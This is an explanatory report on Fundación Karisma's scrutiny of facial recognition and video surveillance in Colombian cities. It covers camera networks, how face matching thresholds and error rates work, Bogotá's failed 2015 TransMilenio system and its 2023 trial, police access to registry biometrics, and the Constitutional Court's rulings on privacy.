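# Fundación Karisma on facial recognition and video surveillance in Colombian cities

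## Karisma, the camera networks and how facial recognition works

Fundación Karisma, founded in 2003, is a Colombian civil society organisation that works on human rights in digital technology. Privacy International, a British campaign group that has funded some of its research, says Karisma aims to support the good use of technology in public policy and social life in Colombia and the wider region. Karisma's subjects range from open science to violence against women online. In its work on surveillance, it studies how police, city governments and transport companies buy cameras, what software they attach to them, and under which rules. Its main case is TransMilenio, Bogotá's bus rapid transit system, where the authorities turned to facial recognition in 2015 and again in 2023. Facial recognition software turns the image of a face into a numerical template and scores how similar that template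 is to others in a database.

Karisma's digital security and privacy laboratory, K+LAB, does much of the technical work. Karisma's annual report for 2022 lists the lab's technical observation of that year's legislative elections, its comments on a draft cybersecurity decree and its workshops for social organisations.

Karisma mostly investigates surveillance from outside, by reading public contracts, collecting official statements and sending information requests to the authorities. *Análisis del fallido sistema de videovigilancia inteligente para Transmilenio* (Sáenz and Spanger, 2018) used the press and the websites of the institutions involved, partly to find out how much an interested citizen could learn that way. Anyone can check this kind of evidence, and it is good for establishing what an authority bought and promised, but measuring how often a system picks out the wrong person requires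 access to the running system or its logs.

### The institutions

Colombian cities have no police forces of their own, so a mayor may pay for cameras that officers of the National Police then use. The National Police also has its own system for searching fingerprints and faces, the Automated Biometric Identification System (ABIS). Bogotá's security secretariat runs the C4, a command centre that brings together camera feeds and emergency response. The city's bus system and the public company that manages it are both called TransMilenio, and they have a separate control centre.

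The Registraduría, the national civil registry, issues identity cards and holds cardholders' fingerprints and face images, which makes its database valuable to anyone who wants to identify strangers. Prosecutors at the Fiscalía General de la Nación direct criminal investigations. The Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio (SIC) regulates data protection, consumer protection and competition.

### How large the networks are, and which cameras identify faces

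Most public cameras in Colombia only send pictures to a screen or a recorder, and a person has to notice something. TransMilenio has about 2,800 cameras, 2,000 for security and 800 for monitoring the bus service, according to Semana's *Más de 2.800 cámaras vigilan TransMilenio* (2026). Operators, technicians and police officers follow events across 77 stations. Bogotá's mobility department credits the control centre's work with 959 arrests between January and mid-June 2026. Police made 878 of these arrests after catching someone in the act and 81 on a court order. A facial recognition system that searches for wanted people would mainly add to the court-order arrests, which were about 8% of the total, and would do little about a pickpocket who isn't yet wanted.

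The city's own network is bigger and in poor repair. Bogotá owns 5,824 cameras, or one for every 1,363 residents, and 1,599 of them (27%) do not work, according to figures from city councillor Quena Ribadeneira in Noticias RCN's *Cámaras de seguridad en Bogotá* (2026). Only three in ten of the cameras linked to the C4 belong to the city. Ribadeneira complains that Bogotá has too few working cameras, which is fairly typical of the political pressure on this subject. Infobae's *Inseguridad en Bogotá* reports the city ombudsman's finding that the cameras aboard TransMilenio buses do not feed into the C4 because the software is incompatible.

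Newer purchases add automatic recognition, but often of number plates. A project document from Regalías Bogotá (2026), the city's site for investments funded by resource royalties, describes plate readers on bridges and camera posts that would build a database for the National Police. These cameras can reveal much about a driver's movements, but they do not identify faces. Pulzo's *Bogotá prueba moderna tecnología con IA que convierte postes de luz* (2026) describes the city's pilot of AI street lighting as a way to monitor the city in real time, but "artificial intelligence" is an even looser label than "automatic recognition" and is not enough to classify the system as facial recognition.

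Bucaramanga, a city in the north-east, is the clearest current example of cameras that identify faces. In October 2026 El Espectador's *Bucaramanga instala más de 100 cámaras con reconocimiento facial* (2026) announced more than 100 cameras for faces and plates. Moreno's *Bucaramanga prepara una nueva red de vigilancia con cámaras inteligentes* (2026) lists 80 plate readers and just over 20 facial recognition devices, at a cost of about 10,000 million pesos, or roughly US$3 million. Only about a fifth of the devices in the headline therefore read faces. In early December *Parque Fontana estrena cámaras inteligentes que identificarán rostros y placas en Bucaramanga* (2026), in the local newspaper Vanguardia, reported new cameras in a park, linked to the police emergency system. Days later the city began installing 217 cameras, the first renewal of its public network in more than a decade,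 according to Vanguardia's *Nuevos ‘ojos’ vigilarán a Bucaramanga para recuperar la seguridad* (2026).

Cárdenas (2026), in *Bucaramanga tendrá su primer Observatorio del Delito, con monitoreo las 24 horas*, counted 93 broken cameras awaiting replacement in November and described a new analysis centre that will work with the police, prosecutors and the army. Cárdenas (2026), in *Cámaras LPR en Bucaramanga*, reported that the Bucaramanga mayor's office keeps the locations of its licence plate readers secret. This makes it harder for outside groups such as Karisma to scrutinise them.

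Cartagena began installing cameras that recognise faces and number plates in July 2026, and its security agency clarified that they would not issue traffic fines, according to El Universal's *Reconocimiento facial y de placas* (2026). Cifuentes (2026) reported in *Barrancabermeja estrena centro de monitoreo 24/7* that Barrancabermeja had opened a round-the-clock monitoring centre with 110 cameras at 29 points, though this does not in itself show that the city uses facial recognition.

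### From a face to an alert

Suppose a woman walks through a station where a camera is linked to a watchlist, a set of face records of wanted people. The software first finds her face in the picture (detection), then rotates and resizes it to a standard position (alignment). A neural network converts the result into a template, a long list of numbers that should be similar for two photographs of the same person and different for two different people. The software compares her template with every template on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score. If a score reaches a set threshold, the system raises an alert, and an operator or officer decides what to do.

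The threshold is a policy choice. Grother (2026), a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes in the presentation *Face Recognition* that the system's owner sets it. A high threshold produces fewer false matches, in which the system declares two different people to be the same person, but more false non-matches, in which it fails to recognise someone who is in the database. A low threshold does the reverse.

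Each developer uses its own scale for similarity scores, and the scores are not probabilities. In Grother's example, which uses photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, one recent algorithm scored the comparison at 6,803.72 and another at 0.4118, and both scores were strong matches. Two algorithms from 2014 failed on the same task. If an official tells a court that a suspect "scored 90", the court therefore learns very little unless the developer, version and threshold are also on record.

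In facial recognition, verification compares one face with one stored record to confirm a claimed identity, as at an airport passport gate. Identification compares one face with many records to find out who the person is. Identification is harder because each wrong record in the database is another chance of a false match.

Facial recognition can also be either live or retrospective. Live systems try to identify passers-by as the camera films them. Retrospective searches are run later on a stored photograph or recording, typically after a crime. In a retrospective search, the police can skip the threshold and have an examiner look through the most similar candidates. Without a threshold, a live system would return candidates for everyone who walked past, so its usefulness depends heavily on the threshold.

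### How accurate it is now

Karisma's published statements on error and bias date from 2018 and 2023, and the technology has changed since. Sáenz and Spanger wrote that light, angle, distance and sharpness affect the result, which is still true. They also wrote that accuracy requires very similar images, but the best current software can be accurate without them. Grother placed a 2004 portrait of himself in a database with 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms. They ranked the right record first, with a high score, even from a photograph in full profile and others with shadow or a tilted head. Most of them still failed on a few difficult photographs.

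In 2024 an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people it should have found in NIST's one-to-many test, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). In August 2026 the French supplier IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in the latest round of the same test.

Grother says a face search will succeed every time if the algorithm is recent and among the leaders, the database holds a photograph of the person that is not too old, and the new image has only limited quality problems. Images from a camera high on a station wall often fail the last condition. Grother also shows that very small images, such as a face 32 pixels by 24, can produce high similarity scores between strangers, so poor pictures can cause false matches as well as missed ones. NIST tests video of uncooperative people in a separate benchmark, so the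 0.15% figure should not be applied to a crowded bus platform.

In 2019 NIST found that most facial recognition algorithms performed differently across demographic groups. Current results still show large gaps, which vary greatly between products. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives examples in which the false alarm rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for Eastern European women, and about 19 times higher for West African women. In another example the gap was no more than threefold. These gaps come partly from the test database, which held over three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women and so offered more chances of a wrong match, but that cannot explain a difference anywhere near 200-fold.

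NIST's *FRTE Demographics* links false non-matches strongly to problems with the photo, such as underexposed dark skin or a camera at the wrong height for very tall or short people. Better lighting and camera placement can help prevent these errors. False matches, however, vary between groups even when the photos are excellent, possibly because the developer trained the software on too few faces from some groups.

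NIST's one-to-many demographic test covers people born in Eastern Europe, West Africa, South Asia and East Asia, but nobody from Latin America. The nearest evidence for Colombia is a one-to-one result that Grother presents for a single algorithm and men aged 20 to 35. The algorithm falsely matched two different Polish men about once in 24,000 comparisons and two different Mexican men about once in 2,600, roughly nine times as often. The rate could differ for Colombians, and another algorithm could do better or worse, but the result is a good reason for a Colombian city to demand a test on local faces before it signs a contract.

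### Why most alerts can be wrong when the software is good

Even a low error rate produces many errors when a system scans many people to find a few. Suppose, for illustration, that cameras scan 1,000,000 faces in a day, with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, counted per face against the whole watchlist. Fifty wanted people pass the cameras, and the system recognises 90% of them. These figures do not describe any Colombian system.

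The 50 wanted people produce 45 true alerts, and the 999,950 other faces produce about 100 false ones, so about 31% of the 145 or so alerts are correct. A supplier could truthfully say that 99.99% of innocent passers-by triggered nothing, even though more than two alerts in three pointed at the wrong person.

The share depends heavily on the assumptions. The first row of this table is the example above. The recognition rates for the stricter and looser thresholds are also invented, to show the direction of the trade-off.

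| Scenario | False match rate per face | Wanted people passing | Share recognised | False alerts | True alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 90% | 100 | 45 | 31% |
| Stricter threshold | 1 in 100,000 | 50 | 80% | 10 | 40 | 80% |
| Looser threshold | 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 96% | 1,000 | 48 | 5% |
| Fewer wanted people | 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 90% | 100 | 4.5 | 4% |
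| More wanted people | 1 in 10,000 | 500 | 90% | 100 | 450 | 82% |

The drawback of the stricter threshold is that it lets ten wanted people through, compared with five in the starting example. The number of wanted people who pass the cameras is also usually unknown. TransMilenio's 81 court-order arrests in five and a half months come to about one every two days. There may be far more wanted people on the platforms than arrests, but the arrest count gives no reason to assume 500 a day.

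A longer watchlist also produces more false alerts. If each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, a watchlist of 100 people gives roughly the 1 in 10,000 used here. At the same threshold, a watchlist of 10,000 people gives about 1 in 100, or about 10,000 false alerts a day. These figures treat the comparisons as independent, which is only approximately true. An authority that loads every outstanding warrant into the system would have to raise the threshold sharply, and would then miss more of the people it wants.

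The harm from a false alert depends on how operators and officers respond. If an operator compares the two pictures and dismisses the alert, the passenger never knows. If officers stop people first and check later, a hundred people a day have to explain that they are not the person the system took them for. NIST gives the example of Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain whose system generated thousands of false matches, according to the US Federal Trade Commission.

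### Where the parties stand

The authorities want cameras to help them respond faster and investigate better, and they cite arrests as evidence that cameras do. Pulzo's *Cámaras de videovigilancia en Chapinero permiten identificar red de venta de estupefacientes* (2026) reported that in September 2026 they credited ordinary C4 cameras with exposing a drug-selling network in central Bogotá. Suppliers also cite the benchmark results. The arrests are evidence for ordinary cameras, and the benchmarks are evidence for the software only in test conditions, so neither yet shows that live facial recognition is worth using on Colombian streets.

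Karisma does not oppose cameras as such. Sáenz and Spanger accept that protecting life and property is a legitimate aim, but they treat surveillance as an exceptional power that needs a basis in law, a compelling objective, proof that it is necessary, suitable and proportionate, and judicial control. They want that assessment done in public for each place where cameras are installed, and another done before anyone adds face matching.

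Campaigners for a ban argue, as Sáenz and Spanger do, that identifying people in a public space treats every passer-by as a suspect. They conclude that no threshold or safeguard can make live facial recognition acceptable there. Greater accuracy does not reassure them, because a system that made no mistakes could be used to follow anyone.

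## Whether the cameras work: the TransMilenio systems of 2015 and 2023

The argument for facial recognition in TransMilenio is that it could help police find people wanted by the courts among the millions who ride the system every day. No officer can memorise thousands of faces, but software can compare each passer-by with all of them in seconds. Camera recordings can also help detectives long after a thief has left the station. Sáenz and Spanger accept that cameras help to solve crimes and could reduce crime in particular places, but they object that politicians and news programmes promise far more.

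There is no sign that facial recognition played any part in the 959 arrests that Bogotá's mobility department credited to TransMilenio's control centre in the first half of 2026. Semana describes staff who watch for attempted thefts, fights, suspicious behaviour and medical emergencies. Even the 81 arrests made on a court order did not require facial recognition, because an officer can find a warrant by checking an identity card. It is also unclear how many of the 959 arrests the police would have made without the control centre.

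### Ordinary cameras and crime

The best Colombian evidence on cameras comes from Medellín, the country's second city. In *The Deterrent Effect of Surveillance Cameras on Crime*, Gómez, Mejía and Tobón (2021) studied a programme that placed cameras there almost at random. Cities usually put cameras where crime is worst, so near-random placement makes it easier to separate the effect of the cameras from the character of the place. They found that crimes and arrests both fell where the city installed cameras, and they found no rise in crime in the surrounding areas. Medellín had not added capacity to monitor the new cameras, and prosecutors could not use the footage, so the cameras most likely worked by deterring offenders.

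This is hard to reconcile with what Sáenz and Spanger wrote for Karisma in 2018, that according to several studies, cameras in many cases displace crime instead of reducing it. They cited a 2008 report on San Francisco's cameras and a 2014 digest of research. The Medellín study is more recent, was done in Colombia, and has a design that suits the question better than a simple before-and-after count. It can't rule out every kind of displacement, since a thief might move across the city or take up a different crime, and results from street corners may not apply to bus platforms. Still, it is a good reason to drop the general claim that cameras merely displace crime.

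The result is weaker support for facial recognition. Medellín's cameras deterred crime without identifying anyone, which supports using visible, ordinary cameras. The result also shows why arrests are a poor measure of success. A camera that scares off a thief produces no arrest, and Medellín's programme would have been considered a failure if judged by arrests alone.

### What Bogotá bought in 2015

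TransMilenio's first facial recognition system was due to start on 20 March 2015. Bogotá's security fund, the Fondo de Vigilancia y Seguridad, had bought it while Gustavo Petro was mayor. It used software from the American company FaceFirst. Biometric Update's *Bogotá mass transit system to test biometric security solution* reported that the fund's manager called the system the first of its kind on public transport in Latin America. Extending it to every station and bus would have cost another 200,000 million pesos, or US$77.7 million at the time. The public was receptive. In a Chamber of Commerce survey, 89% of users considered the stations unsafe.

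The manager said that an arrest would follow identification in under 15 seconds, Jaramillo reported in *TransMilenio cameras would allow capture in 15 seconds*. The city also presented the system as able to recognise a journalist in a hat and dark glasses. Sáenz and Spanger thought this might be possible in laboratory conditions but would be difficult in a rush-hour crowd.

The system had 24 facial recognition cameras in five stations: six each at Avenida Jiménez and Ricaurte, and four each at Portal Américas, Portal 80 and Héroes. Another 140 cameras supported them, 120 fixed and 20 able to turn and zoom. Some of the supporting cameras were at two other stations, which had no facial recognition. The total was 164 cameras, but according to Jaramillo's *TransMilenio will install 168 HD video surveillance cameras*, officials had announced 168.

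Sáenz and Spanger noticed that Portal Norte, the busiest station and one of the worst for theft, got no facial recognition cameras. They suspected that the real purpose of such systems is to watch particular areas and the marginalised people in them. The omission of one station is weak evidence for that, especially since Avenida Jiménez also has a serious theft problem and did get cameras.

### The planned path from alert to officer

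Sáenz and Spanger used a technical document by EMTEL, the Popayán telecommunications company that won the contract, to work out how the system was supposed to operate. A computer in each station would compare passengers' faces with a local copy of the database and synchronise that copy with a master copy at TransMilenio's control centre.

If the score indicated a full match, the system would send an alert to the phones of the security staff at that station. If the match was partial or doubtful, someone would compare the images by eye before anyone decided what to do. The supporting cameras would track the person through the station in the meantime. The plan provided ten mobile devices for the staff on the ground and a single operator to run the system.

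This design reserved the visual check for doubtful matches, but a high-scoring match can also be wrong, and a mistaken full match would have gone straight to the people making the stop. EMTEL's plan also called for searching more than a million records within seconds. With that many records, a false match rate of one in a million comparisons would still produce about one false match per passenger, so the threshold would have had to be extremely strict.

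The installers tested the system on 96 records. A test that small can confirm that the cameras, network and alarms are connected, but the software has very few chances to mistake one person for another. It is therefore almost no help in estimating how many false alerts a real watchlist would cause.

### Why it never entered service

By September 2015 the cameras were in place but the system was not running. Jairo Osorio, the security fund's administrative manager, said in a radio interview that staff in the control centre could watch the pictures live but could not record them. The fund had nobody to hand the cameras over to, because the police had no direct connection to the feed.

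A more basic problem was that the 24 cameras were not linked to any set of photographs against which they could compare faces, as the city acknowledged in June 2016 under a new administration. The government secretariat said that the city had not consulted Bogotá's police before the purchase, and that the police did not have the database the system needed. The security fund was by then talking to the police, prosecutors and the Registraduría about building one, and it set itself a six-month deadline. When Sáenz and Spanger wrote their report, they found no sign that anyone had finished the database.

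Officials had also not settled whom the cameras were supposed to find. Sáenz and Spanger found no definition of the target group in the project's original requirements, and the phrase "convicted people" first appeared in the 2016 statement that explained the delay. Officials had at least considered where photographs might come from, since Biometric Update's 2015 report had named the police, prosecutors and Interpol as sources.

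Convicted people are a strange category for a watchlist, because many are already in prison and others have served their sentences and are free to take the bus. The police would presumably want people with outstanding warrants, including suspects whom no court has convicted. Sáenz and Spanger tried to estimate the size of the list but could offer only national figures for 2015: 51,000 convictions and about 260,000 arrests, 50,000 of them in Bogotá. A list of a few hundred dangerous fugitives would need different thresholds, staffing and legal justification from a list of 50,000 people. Karisma also argues that such a database would need a statute, an issue the project's planners had not addressed.

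An expert at Bogotá's Externado university had predicted much of this. He told the press at the launch that the system would need enough officers to respond to alarms, and that old photographs would be useless without proper biometric records of offenders.

In March 2017 the city councillor Julio César Acosta called the system a monument to waste. Sáenz and Spanger agreed about the waste but thought the larger problem, which he had missed, was that a working version would have treated every passenger as a possible suspect. Prieto Otálora (2025) reports in *Rostros en la mira*, a journalism thesis at the Universidad del Rosario, that the city's security secretariat put the cameras back into use in 2018 for ordinary surveillance. TransMilenio told her that FaceFirst's software had never been activated because the police had not supplied the "blacklist".

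Football clubs and city governments were meanwhile trying another way to get a database of faces. Sáenz and Spanger describe the Atanasio Girardot stadium in Medellín, which had more than 170 cameras and a programme that photographed fans and recorded their identity card details. If the police saw someone break the rules, they could add that person to a negative list, and a camera that recognised the face would trigger an alert. The organisers knew whose faces they held, which solved the practical problem that had made TransMilenio's system fail. Karisma still objected that the negative list had no clear safeguards for the people on it.

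### How much it cost

Published figures for the cost of the 2015 system range from about 7,700 million to 12,500 million pesos, mostly because some reflect the contract's starting price and others are closer to its final price. The security secretariat told Prieto Otálora that the contract with EMTEL began at 7,753,870,425 pesos and ended, in September 2015, at 11,758,251,357, an increase of 52%. The 12,000 million pesos (US$4.6 million) that Biometric Update reported is close to the final price. The 12,500 million in a press headline cited by Sáenz and Spanger is a little higher, perhaps because the project involved two other agreements.

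They also cite a radio headline that put the price at 387 million pesos per camera. That figure is harder to reconcile, because dividing the final contract value by the 24 facial recognition cameras gives about 490 million each, and dividing it by all 164 cameras gives about 72 million. The best single figure for the system is the final contract value of nearly 11,760 million pesos, for which the city ended up with a set of ordinary cameras.

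### The 2023 trial

The police tried again in October 2023 with software from Corsight AI, an Israeli company, and NewSat, a firm that installs such systems in Latin America. This time they had a watchlist of just over 5,000 people with active court orders in Bogotá, according to Lieutenant Colonel Jader Llerena, who commanded the transport police. Prieto Otálora writes that the Registraduría was to supply the database. Whether or not these arrangements were legal, they addressed the two problems that had made the 2015 project fail.

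The trial lasted 30 days and used 20 cameras. Corsight AI said that in the first two weeks its software led police to six people, one wanted for homicide and five for theft. In the same announcement, the company said that one of the six escaped and police arrested the rest, so the "six arrests" in later headlines may have been five.

Other accounts differ on how many people the system recognised. IFSEC Insider, a security trade publication, reported that it had recognised a further ten people on Bogotá's most wanted list, while Biometric Update's *Corsight’s real-time biometric surveillance in Bogotá public transit results in six arrests* put the number at "at least ten". Prieto Otálora understood the ten as the total number of alerts, six of which ended in a capture. Depending on the reading, the police caught six out of ten or six out of sixteen. Neither fraction measures accuracy, because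 a correct alert may not lead to an arrest if no officer is close enough.

It is also unclear how much of the network the software monitored. Corsight AI says it used four rotating licences, while IFSEC Insider reports two. If each licence covered one camera at a time, the software would have analysed at most four of the 20 feeds at any moment. Six captures would then be a more impressive result per camera, but the trial would provide little evidence of how the software performs when a city runs hundreds of feeds at once.

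The results are encouraging as far as they go. Finding a homicide suspect in a crowd is useful, and the trial shows that live facial recognition can lead officers to wanted people in Bogotá's stations. But every figure for the results comes from the company that sells the software, and the ones that would allow a fair judgement are missing:

- Corsight AI gave no number of false alerts, so nobody outside the trial can tell whether officers stopped six wrong people or six hundred.
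- It did not say how many faces the cameras scanned, which makes it impossible to calculate a false match rate.
- Nobody reported how many people on the watchlist walked past unrecognised.
- The announcement covers a 30-day trial but gives arrests only for the first two weeks.
- There was no comparison with similar stations, or similar weeks, without the software.

Police made 81 court-order arrests in TransMilenio in early 2026, about seven a fortnight across the network, apparently without facial recognition. The 2023 trial produced six in a fortnight from 20 cameras. Those six could be a large addition to the normal number, or they could include people whom officers would have caught anyway at an identity check. The figures can't show which, because the two periods are more than two years apart. The police could have answered much of this question in 2023 by publishing the number of court-order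 arrests at the same stations in the weeks before the trial.

They could also have cheaply measured how often the software missed people on the watchlist. Volunteers whose photographs were on the list would have walked past the cameras a known number of times while someone counted how often the system recognised them. A log of every alert, with the officer's conclusion, would have shown how often the software flagged the wrong person.

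Llerena had said the pilot would show the system's faults and strengths so that the authorities could decide on its future use. Prieto Otálora found no public evaluation of that kind. Andrés Macías, a security specialist at the Externado university, told her that the authorities may have lost interest in publicising the results because the system had not worked or because their priorities had changed, but he was guessing. He also said that the known results do not show whether the tool is effective. In 2018, Sáenz and Spanger had asked for indicators of effectiveness to justify spending on surveillance, which the 2023 figures do not provide.

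### The 786 cameras and TransMilenio's denial

Press reports in 2023 made the trial sound much larger than it was. Prieto Otálora collected headlines and articles that put the number of facial recognition or "biometric" cameras in TransMilenio at 783, 786 or 788, and she found similar claims from the mayor's office. Most likely, they confused the whole camera network with the trial. Biometric Update reported that TransMilenio had almost 800 cameras in total, of which only 20 took part. The others might be used for facial recognition one day, since a city can connect the software to an ordinary camera if the picture is good enough.

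TransMilenio's account seems to contradict this. The company told Prieto Otálora, in reply to an information request, that it had no facial recognition system operating in its video surveillance "to date", and that judicial use of the technology was a matter for the competent authorities. She took this as a denial of something the press had plainly documented.

The dates make the contradiction smaller. The thesis dates her request to 9 June 2023, four months before the trial. If that is right, the company replied before Corsight's software arrived. But the date may be a slip for 2024. Her follow-up request, which the thesis dates to 28 June 2023, confronted TransMilenio with press coverage of the cameras, and the replies continue until 24 July 2024. If she wrote in 2024, the company replied months after the 30-day trial had ended. On either date the reply could be literally true, especially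 as the police ran the trial, not TransMilenio, but it was unhelpful to someone who wanted to know what had happened.

The security secretariat also denied buying facial recognition, but it confirmed that in 2023 it bought a "forensic" video analysis system for investigating offences. Prieto Otálora treats this as a different technology because it works on stored video. But software that compares people in a recording with a set of images is doing a retrospective search if it compares their faces, and it is unclear from the secretariat's description whether this system does. An office that searches faces in recordings could therefore truthfully answer no to a citizen who asks only about "facial recognition cameras".

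### Cameras out of service

Facial recognition depends on working cameras, and in late 2026 TransMilenio was disputing how many of its cameras worked. Councillor Diana Diago said that 617 of the 1,688 cameras in its stations, or 36.6%, were faulty. Noticias RCN's *En Transmilenio el 36% de las cámaras no funcionan como deberían* (2026) reported that 449 were out of service and 168 worked only partly. Diago took the numbers from TransMilenio's reply to her information request, but El Espectador's *¿Qué pasa con las cámaras de Transmilenio?* (2026) reported at the end of October that the company had answered her complaint with figures that contradicted it. Semana reported a larger total of 2,800 cameras in June, which probably includes cameras along the bus corridors.

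Diago said TransMilenio had admitted it had no maintenance protocol for the cameras. The company told her that it schedules repairs based on the order in which reports come in, its work programme and technical conditions, although she says it knows where in each station crime is concentrated. Passengers reported 9,498 thefts in the stations between the start of the year and early November.

If cameras deter thieves in Bogotá as they did in Medellín, repairing them is cheaper than adding facial recognition and better supported by evidence. The new maintenance contract is worth 517 million pesos, about 4% of what the city paid for the 2015 system, before adjusting for inflation. Work under the contract had not begun in early November, and Diago could not get a starting date.

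## The legal basis for police face searches and the limits Karisma demands

TransMilenio's live trial lasted only 30 days, but the National Police can also search for faces with ABIS. The system draws on the Registraduría's biometric records, according to *Chécheres, juguetes y armas* (roughly, "junk, toys and weapons"), Fundación Karisma's 2023 inventory of police technology. Officers can compare a picture of a stranger with the faces of identity card holders, who include almost every adult citizen.

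The picture used in a face search can come from any source, so the camera that took it doesn't need facial recognition software. Karisma could not establish whether the police's body cameras, or the drones they bought in 2019, can recognise faces live, but officers could submit a clear frame from either to ABIS afterwards. The lack of a watchlist stopped the 2015 TransMilenio system. ABIS doesn't have that problem because the Registraduría already holds the faces.

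The Registraduría told Karisma that only two public bodies may search its biometric databases: the National Police, under agreement 046 of 2017, and the Fiscalía, under agreement 021 of 2018. It did not specify which police units have access. Karisma thinks officers would normally need a judge's order, but that the rules for this technology seem unclear. To get an order, they would have to explain each search to someone outside the police. If no order is needed, an officer could look up a face from a protest or a private quarrel, possibly without anyone else finding out.

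The police also use the Registraduría's records for verification. A bulletin from the Registraduría Nacional (2024) describes a system that scans an identity card, photographs the person carrying it and checks the face against the registry's records. The National Police was the first body in the country to have it. This kind of check is easier to justify than an ABIS search because the person knows about it. It also gives the Registraduría a practical reason to keep face records, which Karisma would prefer it didn't hold at all.

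### Protesters, football fans and migrants

In November 2019, the day before a national strike, the police announced that a helicopter with facial recognition would fly over Bogotá to identify people who protested violently. Fundación Karisma found no evidence that this led to a single prosecution, and thinks the police were trying to discourage people from protesting. The police may instead have been serious, but a camera looking down on a moving crowd may rarely have captured a usable face. Either way, the announcement could have kept peaceful people at home, since nobody on the street could tell what the helicopter could do. Karisma does not estimate how many people it deterred.

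Karisma also objects to facial recognition in football stadiums, because its use implies that fans need closer watching than other people. This objection is stronger against photographing every fan than against keeping a list of banned ones. A list like the one at Medellín's Atanasio Girardot stadium is much narrower than the Registraduría's database and has a definite purpose. It would be defensible if each ban followed a proven offence, expired after a set time and could be appealed.

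Venezuelan migrants have less choice than football fans. Colombia had about 1.74 million Venezuelan residents in 2021, when the government created a temporary protection permit that lets them work legally. Applicants register online and answer a long survey with questions on topics including sexual orientation, chronic illness and sexually transmitted diseases. They then attend an appointment where officials take their photograph, fingerprints and signature. Valdés and de Brigard (2023) explain in *Biometría, datos personales y migración en Colombia* that the scheme is voluntary, but nobody who wants the permit can refuse any of these steps.

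The migration authority says that biometrics make its procedures faster and identify people more precisely. Valdés and de Brigard, who wrote the guide for Karisma, reply that if fingerprints are more reliable than faces, the state does not need facial biometrics. But facial images still have a use, because an official without a fingerprint reader can compare a face with a photograph, and an identity document needs a photograph anyway. However, a photograph on a card does not require a searchable database of faces, and the authority's reasons do not explain why Venezuelans should hand over more information than Colombians or other foreigners do. Valdés and de Brigard also suggest that the data serve to watch migrants and could be used in court cases, though they acknowledge that the officials who designed the policy do not explicitly give security as a reason. The migration authority runs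 this register, so the police's agreement with the Registraduría does not by itself give ABIS access to it.

### Karisma's argument for a statute

Karisma argues that biometric data are sensitive, that people keep some privacy in public places, and that a searchable database of faces therefore interferes with fundamental rights. It concludes that the state needs a statute and a published proportionality test before using such a database.

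Colombian law supports the claim about sensitive data. Congreso de Colombia's *Ley 1581 de 2012* (2012), the data protection law, treats data as sensitive if they affect a person's privacy or if their misuse could lead to discrimination, and lists biometric data as an example. Article 6 prohibits the processing of sensitive data, with exceptions such as explicit consent and the defence of a right in court. Ordinary footage of people is personal data too, but once software turns their faces into templates, the operator is clearly handling biometric data. Adding face matching to an existing camera is therefore a new legal step, even if the camera itself stays the same.

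Colombia's Constitutional Court held in *Sentencia C-406/22* (2022), a judgment on police access to private security cameras, that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy whether a camera is in a public or a private place, but that the expectation is highest in places such as homes. The Court had already decided cases based on the type of place. In judgment T-407 of 2012, it ruled against cameras in school classrooms. In a later summary of its case law, the Court accepted that protecting pupils is a valid aim, but found that schools have less intrusive ways to do it and that cameras inhibit pupils' self-expression.

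According to the same summary, cameras on mass public transport are legitimate and proportionate. Karisma does not ask the Court to remove TransMilenio's cameras, which would be hard to argue for given that view. It does have to show that face matching changes the assessment, and there is a good case that it does. An ordinary camera records that a woman boarded a bus, while face matching also lets the operator find out who she is and look for her on other days.

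Karisma argues that a face database affects fundamental rights because the police can identify people without their knowledge, people can stay anonymous in the street only by covering their faces, and those who feel watched may avoid protests. The Court has similarly accepted that continuous surveillance leads people to censor how they act and communicate. Karisma also argues that ABIS ignores the presumption of innocence by treating everyone as a suspect. That argument is weaker because it would apply equally to fingerprints. The police compare a print from a burgled house with many people's records without accusing them all of burglary. Faces differ from fingerprints in that a camera can collect them from a whole crowd at a distance, which is a reason to worry more about privacy and protest than about the presumption of innocence.

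The need for a statute follows fairly well from the Court's position that the state may intrude on privacy only for reasons that a law sets out clearly and precisely, and with prior authorisation from a judge except in urgent cases. Under the Court's strict proportionality test, the aim must be compelling, the measure must work, no less harmful measure may be available, and the benefits must outweigh the restriction of rights. The Court mentions better lighting and suitable staff as less invasive ways to improve security.

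It is less clear that the law requires the authorities to publish such a test in advance. The SIC, the data protection regulator, advises camera operators to consider whether they need surveillance and whether something less intrusive would do, but operators could do this privately. Karisma's demand for publication is sensible, since outsiders can't check an assessment they can't see, but its legal case for publication is weaker than its case for a statute.

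### The state's reply

Karisma's complaint that facial recognition works without consent is not decisive, because the authorities can answer that the law already lets them work without the consent of the people they film. Article 2 of Law 1581 exempts databases kept for national security and defence, for intelligence, and for fighting money laundering and terrorist financing. Article 10 waives consent when a public body needs information for its legal functions. Article 237 of the Police Code provides for public and private cameras in public places to be linked to a police network. The police would also be unable to catch fugitives if they needed the fugitives' consent first.

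The case for live facial recognition is stronger when the watchlist contains only people with outstanding court orders, as it reportedly did in the 2023 trial. A judge has already authorised their arrest, so the system helps carry out judicial decisions rather than search generally for suspicious people.

These replies leave a gap in the legal basis for face searches. The exemption for national security does not obviously cover a search for bus thieves or the Registraduría's database, which is kept to identify citizens. Even exempt databases must follow the law's general principles, including a legitimate and defined purpose, restricted access and security. The Corte Constitucional (2020) upheld article 237 only on condition that whoever handles the footage observes the data protection principles. Article 237 is also a rule about linking cameras, and permission to receive a picture does not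 obviously include permission to identify everyone in it. A court order against one fugitive also does not settle whether the police may scan thousands of other passengers' faces to find him.

### The ruling on private cameras

The Court has come closest to this problem in case D-14799, which led to the 2022 judgment. Article 48 of Law 2197 of 2022 had given the National Police unconditional access to private closed-circuit cameras for "prevention, identification or prosecution". A citizen, Juan Manuel López Molina, challenged the article, and Karisma intervened on his side.

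Karisma conceded that the interference with privacy was reasonable but argued it was disproportionate, because the article made no distinction between types of information and ignored people's rights over their data. It asked the Court to keep the article on the condition that the police follow the data protection principles, through the person's consent or a judicial or administrative order. The Ministry of Justice also wanted conditions, including prior judicial authorisation where access could affect fundamental rights.

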